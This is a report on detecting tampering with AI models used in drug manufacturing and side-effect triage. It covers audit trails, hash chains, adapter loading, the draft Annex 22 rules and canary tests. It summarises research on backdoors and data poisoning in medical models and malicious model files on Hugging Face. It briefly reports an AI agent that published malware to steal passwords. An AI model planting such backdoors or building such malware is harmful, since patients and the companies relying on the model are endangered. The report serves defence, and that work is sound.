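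The last row produces by far the most entries but takes little space. At 500 bytes per answer and 10,000 reports a month, the log grows by 60 megabytes a year. The server can't recompute the digest of a 14-gigabyte base model for every report, so it should compute it when it loads the files and attach the result to each answer. It has to update the combined digest whenever a part changes, including when an adapter is added while the server is running.

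### Adapters loaded while the server is running

vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, can load and remove adapters without a restart. Its documentation warns of security risks and advises against using the feature in production, except in an isolated and fully trusted environment.

A company that allows adapters to be loaded while the server is running needs a dedicated log entry for each one, because the usual records show almost nothing. No file changes, and the request can come from a program that never logs in as a user. According to Red Hat, the only trace is a standard HTTP 200, the code a web server returns when a request succeeds. That code doesn't identify the adapter. According to an older version of the vLLM documentation, the server logs a warning when the feature is active, but this shows only that adapters can be loaded, not that anyone has loaded one. A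 useful entry would contain the adapter's digest, the account and machine behind the request, and the times of loading and removal. The server should write the entry before the adapter is first used, and should not load the adapter if it can't write the entry.

The triage assistant uses one adapter and changes it a few times a year, so leaving the feature off is better still. If the server loads the approved adapter at start-up, every change requires a restart, which triggers the digest check. Red Hat describes policies that stop a server from starting if someone has enabled the feature, and monitoring that raises an alarm when an unfamiliar machine sends the server a request. Software can also check the list of models a server offers, though a check once a minute could miss an adapter that was there for 30 seconds.

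Some companies can't easily do without run-time loading. AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading* describes a platform that runs many adapters on shared servers and requires this feature. Without it, a company with 50 adapters on one base model would have to interrupt all of them to update one. Such a company should at least accept loading requests only from the platform's own control program, which should check each adapter's digest against the approved list.

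### Chained entries

Clause 12.3 forbids users to edit the audit trail, but somebody always administers the database that holds it. A hash chain makes an administrator's edits detectable. The software computes a digest d for each entry e from that entry and the digest before it,

dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where H is the digest function and ‖ joins two values, as in the security chip's register. Suppose an administrator, j.holt, loads an unapproved adapter in June, removes it two days later, and then edits the second entry to show the approved adapter's digest, 9ab2…17. The digests are invented and shortened.

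| Original entry | Stored digest | Recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 11 June, 09:10: k.meyer adds 12 documents to the index, change request 311 | 3f90…a1 | 3f90…a1 |
| 2. 11 June, 18:00: j.holt loads adapter 5d08…c4, no change request | c27e…58 | 08b4…ee |
| 3. 13 June, 18:00: j.holt removes the adapter | 71da…0c | e951…37 |

The second entry no longer matches its stored digest, so the chain breaks there. If j.holt overwrites that digest as well, the break moves to the third entry, whose stored digest depends on the old value c27e…58.

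An administrator who alters an entry and recomputes every later digest ends up with a consistent chain. To detect this, the company can copy the latest digest every hour to a system that the administrator can't change. The rewritten chain then won't match the copy, so only entries less than an hour old can be edited without detection. The copy also reveals deletions from the end of the log, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. Events that the software never logged can't be detected from the chain.

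The PIC/S draft suggests hash codes for electronic records signed on paper and checksums for moving data to an archive, but it doesn't require chained entries. It allows alternatives that give the same or better control, so a company could add a chain without waiting for the rules to include one.

### Which reports and batches to check again

Suppose the company checks its digests every Sunday at 02:00, and both the 7 June and 14 June checks pass. On Monday, a reviewer finds the entry for the unapproved adapter. The company now has to decide which side-effect reports a physician should reassess. Each reassessment takes about five minutes.

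| Evidence available | Reports to reassess | Physician's time |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two good checks | All from that week: about 2,330 | 194 hours |
| Also the times of loading and removal | Those from 48 hours: about 670 | 56 hours |
| Also the digest behind each answer, which shows that one of four servers used the adapter | About 170 | 14 hours |

The figures assume 10,000 reports a month, arriving evenly and shared equally among the servers. The company can shorten the work further by running the 170 stored reports through the approved assistant, which takes about three minutes at one report per second. The physician would then start with the reports whose ratings differ. If someone planted a document, the log of retrieved passages also narrows the set of reports to check, since the document could have affected only those for which the search returned it.

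In a factory, the record can also keep a problem from reaching patients. Suppose a line fills three batches a day, and the system passes checks at 06:00 on Monday and Thursday. The nine batches filled between those checks are still in doubt. If the audit trail shows that somebody relaxed the cut-off on Tuesday at 16:00 and restored it on Wednesday at 10:00, only three batches passed through the altered system. Under clause 12.8, the company is expected to review the audit trail before releasing a batch unless it can justify a later review, so those three should still be in the warehouse, where staff can reinspect the vials.

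These reconstructions depend on an accurate system clock. Setting it back by a day before loading an adapter would lead investigators to examine the wrong reports, which is why clause 12.3 treats a change to the system time like a change to the audit trail.

### Authorised insiders and stolen accounts

A data scientist who is allowed to install adapters can install a poisoned one, and the log will record an authorised person doing an authorised job. Segregation of duties makes this harder. If one person trains the adapter, another approves it and a third installs it, the installer can't swap the file without creating a mismatch between the digest in the log and the one in the approval. A reviewer can notice the mismatch without knowing machine learning. But the person who trained the adapter can still submit a poisoned file for approval, and every later log entry will look normal. The audit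 trail then helps only afterwards, by identifying who trained the adapter, though the prospect of being identified may deter some people.

People disagree about how independent the reviewer should be. ISPE fears that companies could use clause 12.6 to hand the review of laboratory audit trails to the IT department. It cites FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), under which the people who review a record should also review its audit trail. This is sensible for test results, because a laboratory supervisor can recognise a suspicious repeat test and an IT administrator probably can't. But the people who best understand a model's audit trail are often the ones who changed the model. The quality department could instead compare digests with approvals and call in a data scientist from another team when they don't match.

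If an intruder uses a stolen account, the log attributes the intruder's actions to the account's owner. The draft requires multifactor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone, for logins to critical systems from outside the company's controlled perimeter. An intruder already inside the network might need only the password. EMA's inspectors suggest reviewers look for changes on unusual dates, at unusual hours or by unusual users. This would catch a careless intruder but not one who works during office hours.

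Recording where each login came from would help more. Clause 11.9 doesn't list the machine or network address among the details to log, so a thief's login from an unknown computer looks the same in the log as the owner's. The US rule in the eCFR comes closer because it lists device checks, where appropriate, on the source of an instruction. A company can add the address to its own log at almost no cost.

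### Logs that only the vendor can see

When a vendor runs the model, the log of changes to its weights is on the vendor's servers, but the draft still holds the customer fully responsible. Clause 7.5 requires a contract that covers incident reports, audits, communication about security problems, and the customer's chance to test new versions before release. ISPE wants to delete this clause, partly because suppliers of other outsourced work usually keep the detailed evidence in their own quality systems, while the customer keeps proof that it assessed and monitored them.

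That arrangement works when a supplier's process doesn't change between audits. A hosted model can change on any day, and an annual audit would reveal the change months later. A drug company could ask the vendor for a dated entry for every change to the weights, filters or standing instructions behind its service, which is a narrower request than full access to the vendor's logs. Large vendors may refuse a small customer even this, and the customer then has to decide whether the work is too critical for that service.

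The company can always log its own side of each exchange, including the report it sent, the answer, the time, and any version code the vendor returned. The codes are weak evidence, since Ristea and Mavroudis saw them change constantly under the same model name. But if the vendor later admits to a fault between two dates, the company can use its log to find the affected reports the same day.

### Poison that arrived with approval

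Audit trails are weakest against poisoned data that entered through the proper route. For example, a contractor delivers a poisoned dataset, a reviewer approves it, the training job runs on schedule and the quality team releases the adapter. The log is accurate, and everyone in it was authorized to act. Checking it more often or more carefully wouldn't help, because its entries are no different from those of a clean release.

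Defenders of audit trails can fairly reply that screening and monitoring are meant to find such poison, and that the log becomes useful after one of them has found it. Suppose a control chart shows in September that the assistant underrates one product's reports, and the company traces the problem to the contractor's dataset. If the log records the digest of the dataset used in every training job, a single search shows which other adapters were trained on it, when each one went into use and which reports each one rated. Without those entries, the company would have to ask its data scientists what they remember using in the spring.

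## Whether critical uses should be limited to frozen, deterministic models

Audit trails and canary tests are easiest to interpret when nobody expects the model to change. For critical uses in manufacturing, the draft Annex 22 from European inspectors and PIC/S accepts only models that are static (their weights stay fixed during use) and deterministic (identical inputs give identical outputs). Critical uses are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft also explicitly excludes generative AI and large language models from these uses.

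A vial-inspection model is usually both static and deterministic. If it retrained itself every night on the day's photographs, it would no longer be static. A language model that drafts the conclusions of an investigation is usually not deterministic, because it can word the same conclusion differently each time. A manufacturer may still use it for non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that its output is suitable.

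### The case for the limit

An exact canary comparison requires a deterministic model, because otherwise a single changed answer could be due to chance rather than a change in the system. Determinism also helps investigators after an accident. If a cracked vial reaches a hospital, they can run its photograph through the approved model again. If the model accepts the vial a second time, it has a fault that testing missed. If it rejects the vial, the line was probably not running the approved system that day. If the model's answers varied by chance, neither result would show which of these had happened.

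Freezing the weights also prevents one kind of poisoning. A model that learns during use gets its training examples from the people who work with it, so an attacker may be able to poison it without access to any model file. For example, an operator who repeatedly overrode the model's correct rejections of cracked vials would teach it to accept them.

Language models raise further problems, which Drapeau (2026) describes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, though he doubts that the exclusion will last. A manufacturer can't show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. If it asks the model to explain an answer, the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached the answer. A high probability for the next word doesn't mean that the statement is true, so the model can't reliably flag its own doubtful answers. The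 most important problem for tampering is that a company can't keep a hosted model under configuration control if it can't see when the vendor changes it.

### The case against a ban by model type

One of the main themes of the consultation was that the annex shouldn't ban a technology outright, according to Paris's report on an April talk by Brendan Cuddy, the head of EMA's inspectors' group. In February, industry associations had already asked regulators to consider allowing language models in critical manufacturing uses under a "robust risk-based framework". The regulators replied that they had no position yet, according to the meeting notes from EMA (2026).

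EFPIA's *Position on the use of artificial intelligence in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) predates the draft annex but gives the reasoning behind this request. EFPIA wants regulators to judge risk by what a company uses a model for and how much the model influences patient safety or a regulatory decision. The company would then provide evidence in proportion to that risk.

For example, a language model might read finished batch records and flag suspicious pages for a second look. If staff still read every page, the model can only add to the existing checks. A deterministic model that releases batches without human involvement could do far more harm. The draft partly accounts for this difference, because its exclusion applies only to critical uses and this kind of review might not count as one. The disagreement is over whether any controls could make a language model safe enough for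 a critical use.

Supporters of such controls point out that drug factories already manage variable processes. Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* compares probabilistic AI with visual inspection, where validation teams have long dealt with variability. Drapeau compares it with employees, who may give different answers on different days. Factories train them, define their tasks and monitor their work. He would approve a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and reassess the approval if any of these changed.

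Drapeau would also test whether reviewers can find specific faults, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. This is a good idea. A perfect score on 59 planted faults would be reasonable evidence that a reviewer catches more than 95% of faults of that kind, because a reviewer who catches only 95% has a 4.8% chance (0.95^59) of catching all 59.

The comparison with human variability is weaker for tampering, because statistical limits work best against random errors. Suppose a manufacturer accepts a model that misses up to 1% of cracked vials. If 0.5% of cracked vials come from one glass supplier, an attacker could make the model miss all of that supplier's cracked vials and still keep it within the limit. Human inspectors also miss cracks, but they rarely all miss the cracks in one supplier's vials.

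Human review has a similar weakness. In the case Bhandari described in Pharmaceutical Online, the quality team approved each low risk rating because it looked plausible. A tampered language model could add a persuasive justification to every wrong rating. Reviewers who check references against the originals should catch invented ones, but they are less likely to notice that the model always interprets one product's incidents mildly.

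EFPIA's position on disclosure also makes its flexible approach harder to apply. EFPIA opposes routinely giving regulators the training data, model architecture and development logs, partly because suppliers may treat them as trade secrets. If a supplier also withholds them from the company using the model, the company's risk assessment has to rely on tests of the finished model, which can miss a backdoor.

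A drawback of the exclusion is that the clause on detecting unauthorised changes is optional for language models in non-critical uses, where manufacturers "may" consider the annex's principles "where applicable". These are the models that people most often modify with downloaded adapters. Annex 11 still applies to the computer system, but manufacturers have an incentive to call a use non-critical on the grounds that a person signs the result. Drapeau also notes that the draft never mentions agents, which can take actions as well as write text. The exclusion covers agents built on language models in critical uses, but the draft has no specific controls on what they do in non-critical ones.

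### The consultation and the workshop

The inspectors split Annex 22 from their revision of Annex 11 in 2025, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2025). The consultation ran from July to 7 October that year and drew about 1,300 comments.

EMA then organised a workshop on possible safeguards for 30 June and 1 July 2026. It asked experts how well guardrails work, meaning checks around a model, such as software that blocks an answer that cites a nonexistent document. EMA also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough, and whether guardrails could take so much work that using the model no longer made sense.

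The workshop's first day was for presentations, and the drafting group reviewed them in private on the second. EMA had invited academics and other regulators, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry associations for all six topics. The shortest talk, 25 minutes near the end of the day, was on cybersecurity and outsourced work, a topic that included EMA's question about whether Annex 22 needs its own wording on tampering.

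EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that EMA is reconsidering the exclusion, though he says this is his own interpretation. The exclusion remains in the published draft.

In February, EMA expected to publish the final Annex 22 by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting put publication in early 2027. EMA's work plan for the inspectors still has them sending a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. The annex was still a draft on 4 November, when Bhandari's column appeared, and there seems to have been no announcement of its adoption since. The inspectors had scheduled their last meeting of the year for 25 and 26 November.

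### Why a language model's answers vary

The draft excludes language models because of the two conditions it sets, so it matters whether a language model could meet them. A company that has the model's files can easily freeze the weights, but making the answers repeatable takes more work.

The random choice of tokens is easy to control. Computers generate random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. At temperature zero, the model takes the token with the highest score instead of choosing at random.

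The rounding differences between busy and quiet servers are harder to remove. On a quiet server, the software may split a long sum into parts so that different sections of the graphics card can work on it at once. On a busy server, one section may compute the whole sum, which can change the last digits of a token's score.

Such a small difference matters only if two tokens are almost tied. If "probably" scores 14.2501 and "possibly" scores 14.2500, a shift of 0.0002 in either score can change which word the model picks. The model then continues from a different word, so the rest of the answer may differ too.

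Long answers are therefore much more likely to vary than short ones. If rounding changes one token in 2,000, a one-token rating would differ in one run in 2,000, and a 400-token justification would differ in 18% of runs (1 − 0.9995^400).

The serving software that LMSYS described in 2025 removes these differences but causes an average slowdown of roughly a third. With a fixed seed, even randomly sampled answers become repeatable. This works as long as the company keeps the same software and the same type of graphics card.

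A frozen language model on such a server would meet the draft's definitions of static and deterministic, yet the draft would exclude it by name. The final annex could fix this inconsistency by requiring frozen weights and repeatable answers, whatever the technology. Drapeau's objections about test data, explanations and confidence would still apply, and they are better reasons for caution than variability in the model's answers.

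### What repeatable answers change for tamper detection

The draft combines frozen weights, which make a digest useful, with repeatable answers, which make a canary set more sensitive.

| Model | Checking digests | Checking canary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights, repeatable answers | Any difference needs an explanation | A single changed answer justifies an investigation |
| Frozen weights, varying answers | Any difference needs an explanation | The company has to repeat each canary and compare frequencies |
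| Learns during use | Staff have to match each difference to an authorised update | The stored answer may be out of date |

Canary tests still work when a model's answers vary, but they need more runs. Suppose a company has 300 canaries, all of them serious reports, and the unaltered assistant rates each one correctly in 95% of runs. If the company runs each canary once a night, an average of 15 get the wrong rating by chance, and it couldn't distinguish these from one whose rating tampering had permanently changed. If it runs each canary four times a night, the chance that an unaffected one gets the wrong rating all four times is 0.05^4, or 1 in 160,000. With 300 canaries, that causes a false alarm less than once a year on average. The 1,200 runs take 20 minutes at one per second.

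Smaller changes are harder to find this way. If tampering lowers the share of correct ratings for one canary from 95% to 85%, four runs will almost never reveal it. A repeatable model that reports its scores would show the change after one run. A company can get most of this benefit without special software by recording the probability of "serious" instead of sampling a rating. Rounding might move that probability from 0.93120 to 0.93118, so the company could ignore differences below 0.001 and investigate larger ones.

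The triage assistant needs one more precaution, because its index changes every week and new passages can legitimately change its answers. The company could run the canaries against a frozen copy of the index to test the model, and then against the live index to see what the new documents have changed. Both runs should use the live server's settings, because if the canaries run at temperature zero and real reports at a higher temperature, somebody could tamper with the live setting without affecting the test.

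Repeatable answers don't reveal poisoning that was present at approval. A deterministic language model can also rate a report as serious and then change its rating when someone adds a comma, so a correct rating on one version of a report is limited evidence that the model will rate another version correctly. For a hosted model, only the vendor can make the answers repeatable.

### Repairing a frozen model

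Freezing a model also preserves its faults. If a manufacturer discovers that somebody poisoned the training images for its vial-inspection model, it can stop using the model immediately, but it has to assess any repaired version as a change and usually test it again.

The draft's rules on test data can make that slow. The manufacturer must keep test data separate from training data, and normally can't use the same physical vials for both. If engineers add the cracked vials that exposed the fault to the new training set, they need other vials for the final test. They also need enough test vials for each subgroup. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 1% of cracked vials, it has to catch 299 out of 299, so testing five types of crack to that standard takes 1,495 vials. If one vial in 10,000 has a suitable crack, collecting that many from normal production would take about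 15 million vials, so the manufacturer would probably have to crack vials on purpose.

In the meantime, people have to inspect the vials, or the line has to stop. To avoid this, a manufacturer might keep a suspect model running while it gathers evidence for the replacement. Security updates to the serving software raise a similar problem, since the draft also calls for assessing changes to the surrounding system. An update that alters the rounding could change hundreds of canary scores at once, which gives staff a reason to delay it.

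A vendor that updates its model continuously could repair it for every customer within hours, but customers would have to accept the repair without testing it. A model that keeps learning might also gradually lose a backdoor as it trains on clean data, but nobody could tell when it had become safe.

Manufacturers can keep the model frozen and still prepare for repairs. They can store an earlier approved version, a set of unused test vials and a written plan for manual inspection. Under the draft, a manufacturer may skip a retest if it fully justifies the decision, and this should be easier to justify when it returns to a version that has already passed on the same line. Going back works only if the earlier version wasn't trained on the poisoned images, which the training records should show.

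### The EMA-FDA principles and the FDA's draft guidance

The ten principles that EMA and the FDA published in January 2026 are broader than Annex 22 and exclude no type of model. They cover AI that produces or analyses evidence in laboratory studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and the monitoring of medicines on the market. Under these principles, validation and oversight should be proportionate to the risk in a defined use, and companies should assess the whole system, including how people work with it.

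The principles don't contradict the draft annex, because they are a foundation for later rules, which can be stricter. They are also too general to help much with tampering. Cybersecurity appears only once, in a list of the kinds of standards AI should meet.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 is more specific. Its seven steps begin with defining the question the model helps to answer and end with deciding whether the evidence is good enough for that use. The risk depends on how much the model's output influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A language model that summarises side-effect reports for a physician who reads every original would need less evidence than if it decided which reports the physician sees first. The evidence applies only to the version the company assessed, so this approach depends on detecting tampering as much as the European one does.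 The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, when Drapeau compared it with Annex 22.

American manufacturers must still review what a model writes before using it, even without an exclusion. In April 2026, according to Drapeau, the FDA sent a warning letter with a separate subsection on inappropriate use of AI. The FDA objected that the manufacturer had put AI-generated specifications and production records into use before its quality unit had adequately reviewed them, but it did not object to the type of model.

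Europe has no equivalent of the Annex 22 exclusion for the triage assistant, although EMA's February notes list sorting serious reports among the emerging uses of AI. EMA is preparing question-and-answer guidance on AI in pharmacovigilance, with a public consultation planned for spring 2027, according to notes of a June meeting from EMA (2026). In early results from a survey of regulators and industry, human oversight was the most important topic. If the manufacturing exclusion is kept, a company could be barred from using a language model to make critical decisions about a batch but still be allowed to use the same model to help decide how soon a physician reads a report of liver failure.

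## How likely deliberate tampering is, compared with ordinary error

Checking for tampering takes staff time that a company could spend on ordinary faults, so the company has to judge how often people alter models on purpose. Some security researchers think poisoning is so cheap and so hard to notice that someone will eventually attack a medical model. The opposing view is that most failures come from unrepresentative data, drift and careless updates, and that most of the effort should go into addressing those problems.

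### Cheap to do and slow to find

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for expecting poisoning. It combines 41 security studies and concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can plant a backdoor in a medical model, however much clean data there is. The backdoor then typically works in at least 60% of cases that contain the trigger.

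An attacker could poison a model without access to it or to the training servers. Radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators add records to hospital databases as part of their jobs, and hospitals train models on those records. Building the model in-house doesn't remove the risk, because the same people supply the data. At a drug company, the equivalent would be the staff who enter side-effect reports or the contractors who label them.

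Abtahi and colleagues then worked through eight invented attacks. The table gives six of them, with the team's own confidence in each.

| Invented attack | Who could carry it out | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An X-ray model misses pneumonia in one group of patients | Insider with access to the image archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
| A language model favours certain medicines | Insider who can submit feedback | 6–12 months | Medium |
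| A pathology model shared by many hospitals misclassifies rare cancers | One compromised hospital | Over a year | Medium |
| Fake patients put false histories into medical records | Organised group | Over a year, or never | Low |
| A transplant model favours certain centres | Insider at the allocation network | 3–5 years | Low |
| A supplier's base model has a backdoor | State, competitor or insider at the supplier | Over a year | Medium |

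The paper's detection times are expert judgement. The abstract gives 6 to 12 months as the common range, but the conclusion says detection often takes 12 to 24 months or more. None of the eight attacks was rated high confidence, and the paper says none is a documented incident. Its closing claim that poisoning of clinical AI is a question of when, not if, therefore goes beyond its evidence.

The sample counts are better founded, but they come from laboratory tests, some of them on everyday photographs, and they apply best to rare triggers. In the pneumonia example, an attacker uses about 250 false images in a training set of a million to make the model fail for one group of patients. If that group supplies a tenth of the images and 5% of those show pneumonia, the model also learns from 5,000 correct examples. It would probably still recognise pneumonia in that group, just as a few mislabelled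 liver-failure reports don't change the rating of the rest. The attacker would need a rarer trigger or far more images. For a narrow task with a fixed trigger, however, fewer than 100 samples can work, since Lelle's small classifier needed only 25.

*The Silent Risk* (Poojary, 2026) uses threat modelling and war-gaming to map nine classes of attack onto the pharmacovigilance tasks of report intake, safety-signal detection and submission to regulators. Data poisoning and supply-chain compromise can alter the model. Prompt injection, manipulated text or images, context-window manipulation and jailbreaking work through the model's inputs. Model extraction copies the model, model inversion and membership inference reveal its training data, and denial of service makes it unavailable. Poojary assesses whether these attacks are plausible and does not present them as confirmed incidents.

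Poojary's main concern is that an attack could change seriousness ratings while the case records stay intact and the usual performance figures look normal. Companies also have to submit individual reports and exchange data with one another, so a manipulated case could spread to other companies' databases. An AI agent could also act on a wrong rating before anyone reads it. These are good reasons to expect a wrong rating to have a large effect, but they apply to honest mistakes too, because an accidental error spreads through the same exchanges.

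### Who would gain from altering a model

Abtahi and colleagues suggest several possible attackers: insurers that want to pay fewer claims, drug companies that want doctors to prescribe their products, competitors, groups hostile to certain patients, and states that want a hidden weakness to use in a crisis. They estimate that recruiting 200 to 500 people for the fake-patient attack, for 12 to 18 months at $100 to $400 each, would cost between $20,000 and $200,000. That is very little compared with the sales of a successful medicine, but the attack would also create several hundred potential witnesses.

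Insiders at a drug company may have more mundane motives, such as an operator wanting a batch to pass inspection or a manager wanting fewer serious reports before a regulator's decision. They usually have easier options than poisoning a model. People under this kind of pressure have discarded test results and disabled audit trails, as the FDA warning letters show. The advantage of altering a model is that it keeps producing the wrong result without anyone having to falsify each record.

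Criminals mostly want money. According to HSToday's summary of a report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), they choose victims by how likely the victim is to pay a ransom, how badly it would suffer from downtime and how sensitive its data are. A secretly altered model earns them nothing until they tell the company. They could also demand money by falsely claiming to have altered one, and a company with no record of its approved files would struggle to disprove the claim.

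States have more patience and more resources. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled over 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed about 75% had links to states. The figure covers all kinds of infrastructure, so it shows that states break into important systems, but not that they are interested in the models that sort side-effect reports.

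### Recorded attacks

Public model sites provide the best evidence of real attacks. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Five, or about one in 655,000, were malicious, and together they had 2,428 downloads. There may be fewer victims than the title suggests, because one person or automated program can download a file several times.

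In the main campaign, the attacker hid a remote-control program for Windows in the model file, after the weights. The attacker later changed the chat template, the text that formats every prompt, so that the model would print the command for unpacking the program. Both changes were outside the weights, but changing an approved model's template would still count as tampering. A company that had recorded the digest of the earlier version would have noticed the new template, but it would already have had the hidden program.

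*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. One of the files was still available that day on Ollama, another site for sharing models, where it had 173 downloads. Cornelißen recognised it by its digest without downloading the model.

Other attackers published fakes that contained no working model. According to Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026), some people who tried to run Alibaba's Qwen2 in October got a cryptocurrency miner instead. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. In November, an AI agent published fake models designed to steal passwords and keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The first ran on the agent's own machine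 14 seconds after the upload and exposed the agent's keys. A second, with no weights, appeared five hours later and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The site disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog, the security company that investigated, found no real victim.

Attackers have also altered software used to run models. In December 2024, they added a cryptocurrency miner to several releases of Ultralytics, a popular package for image recognition. A vial-inspection system built on one of those releases would have run the miner alongside its model.

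Attacks on the medicines sector have mostly affected computers and documents, and the damage in the following cases did not depend on altering an AI model. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the US and British governments attributed to the Russian military, disrupted production at the drug company Merck. In late 2020, intruders copied documents about COVID-19 vaccines from EMA. Some later appeared online, and EMA said the attackers had altered some of the correspondence in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. An attack on Synnovis, a British pathology provider, cost £32.7 million and led to at least one patient's death, according to HSToday.

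Falsified research data can affect a model in the same way as a poisoning attack, even if the person who falsified them had no model in mind. In 2019 AveXis, a subsidiary of Novartis, told the FDA that somebody had manipulated some of the animal data for its gene therapy Zolgensma. If a company had trained a toxicity model on those figures, the model would have learned from false data.

The public record contains many attackers who want money, passwords or control of a computer, and hardly any who want a model to give a particular wrong answer. This suggests that attacks meant to cause wrong answers are rarer, but the evidence is weak because a hidden program is much easier to find than a poisoned weight. The rate of one in 655,000 is not a sound estimate of the share of adapters that have backdoors.

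The lack of public reports from drug companies is even weaker evidence that tampering is rare. Suppose the companies use 1,000 models in a year and attackers tamper with ten. If the companies notice a fifth of the attacks and publish a tenth of those they notice, the expected number of public cases is 0.2, and the chance of there being none is about 82% (e^−0.2).

### Ordinary faults and how many reports they affect

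The people who develop, regulate and use medicines seem to worry most about whether AI works properly. EMA and its partners surveyed 273 people, including regulators, industry staff, patients, academics and health professionals. Accuracy and reliability came first in every group "by a substantial margin" (quoted in Taylor, 2026, *Euro Roundup*). RQA (2026), an association for research quality, reported in an August summary that the study's findings were broadly consistent across the groups.

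Respondents ranked seven broad areas and 28 research priorities within them. Langston's slides in *Research priorities* include a robustness question about how AI can remain trustworthy when it faces "changing data, reduced performance over time, incomplete information, or misleading inputs". Only "misleading inputs" suggests an attack, and an honest reporter can also send misleading information. The question doesn't mention altered weights.

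EMA designed the survey to collect views on research needs, so it is better evidence of what people want to study than of what goes wrong. None of the seven areas has security or tampering in its name, so respondents had little opportunity to put tampering first.

Experience with deployed models is more persuasive. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital and reported in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021 that it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. No attacker was involved in this failure, in the deviation tool that rated a packaging site's incidents too low, or in the routing bug that degraded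 Anthropic's models in 2025.

There is less evidence from the drug industry. For example, the 2026 scoping review *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools* covers pharmacies and hospitals but excludes AI used by drug companies.

Some failures that look ordinary may be unrecognised attacks. Abtahi and colleagues warn that investigators could mistake a backdoor aimed at one group of patients for the bias that medical models often show anyway. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related mistake, in which a hospital attributes a fault to a recent attack on the model's inputs when the fault was in the model before the hospital received it. Neither paper estimates how often these mistakes happen.

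Ordinary errors probably affect far more reports than tampering does. Suppose an AI triage assistant receives 10,000 reports a month, 30% of them serious, and correctly rates 95% of the serious ones. It then underrates 150 serious reports a month, or 1,800 a year, without any attack. A malicious adapter that hid every serious report on one product with 15 serious reports a month would add about 170 missed reports in a year. If the chance of this attack is 1% a year, the expected number of additional missed reports is fewer than two a year.

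This comparison leaves out how the errors are distributed. A safety department looks for clusters of serious reports on the same product. If it investigates after ten such reports, ordinary errors delay the investigation by about a day, from day 20 to day 21. With the tampered adapter, the assistant never flags ten, so the department has to notice the problem some other way. One attack can therefore do more harm than its share of the errors suggests, especially if the product has a new and dangerous side effect.

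Some checks, such as control charts and digest checks, can catch honest mistakes as well as attacks, so a company doesn't have to choose between the two risks when using them. Checks such as the weight scanners look mainly for backdoors, and spending on them is hard to justify for a low-risk tool that nobody has yet tested properly on the company's own data.

### AI-assisted attacks since September 2026

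Attacks may be becoming more likely. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). By then, experts had seen a surge in newly discovered software weaknesses but no matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

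The attackers use AI agents to run tools originally built for authorised security tests. The agents are cheap and search exhaustively, but for now they exploit known weaknesses and are noisy enough to detect easily. The NCSC believes that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attacker a foothold in the network.

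An intruder who has a foothold and reaches the right storage can swap an adapter, but must also want to. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. The fake models from November fit this view. They came from an agent that used a model-sharing site to steal passwords. The agent was running ARTEX, the tool that the NCSC says is getting the most attention.

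More break-ins should therefore raise the risk of tampering, but by a smaller proportion than the number of break-ins, because insiders already have access and the risk from them would hardly change. As an invented example, suppose a company's yearly risk of tampering is 0.1% from outsiders and 0.2% from insiders. If break-ins triple and the intruders' aims stay the same, the total risk rises from 0.3% to 0.5%.

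The estimate could also be too low. Poisoning a model used to require someone who understood machine learning, but an AI agent may soon be able to do that work. Intruders who would never have considered altering a model might then try it. The NCSC went further in December than in its annual review, and its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in the leading models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. The sensible response for a drug company is to start by limiting who can write to its model storage, since that also protects against ransomware and theft.

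### Incident reports and audits that would give a rate

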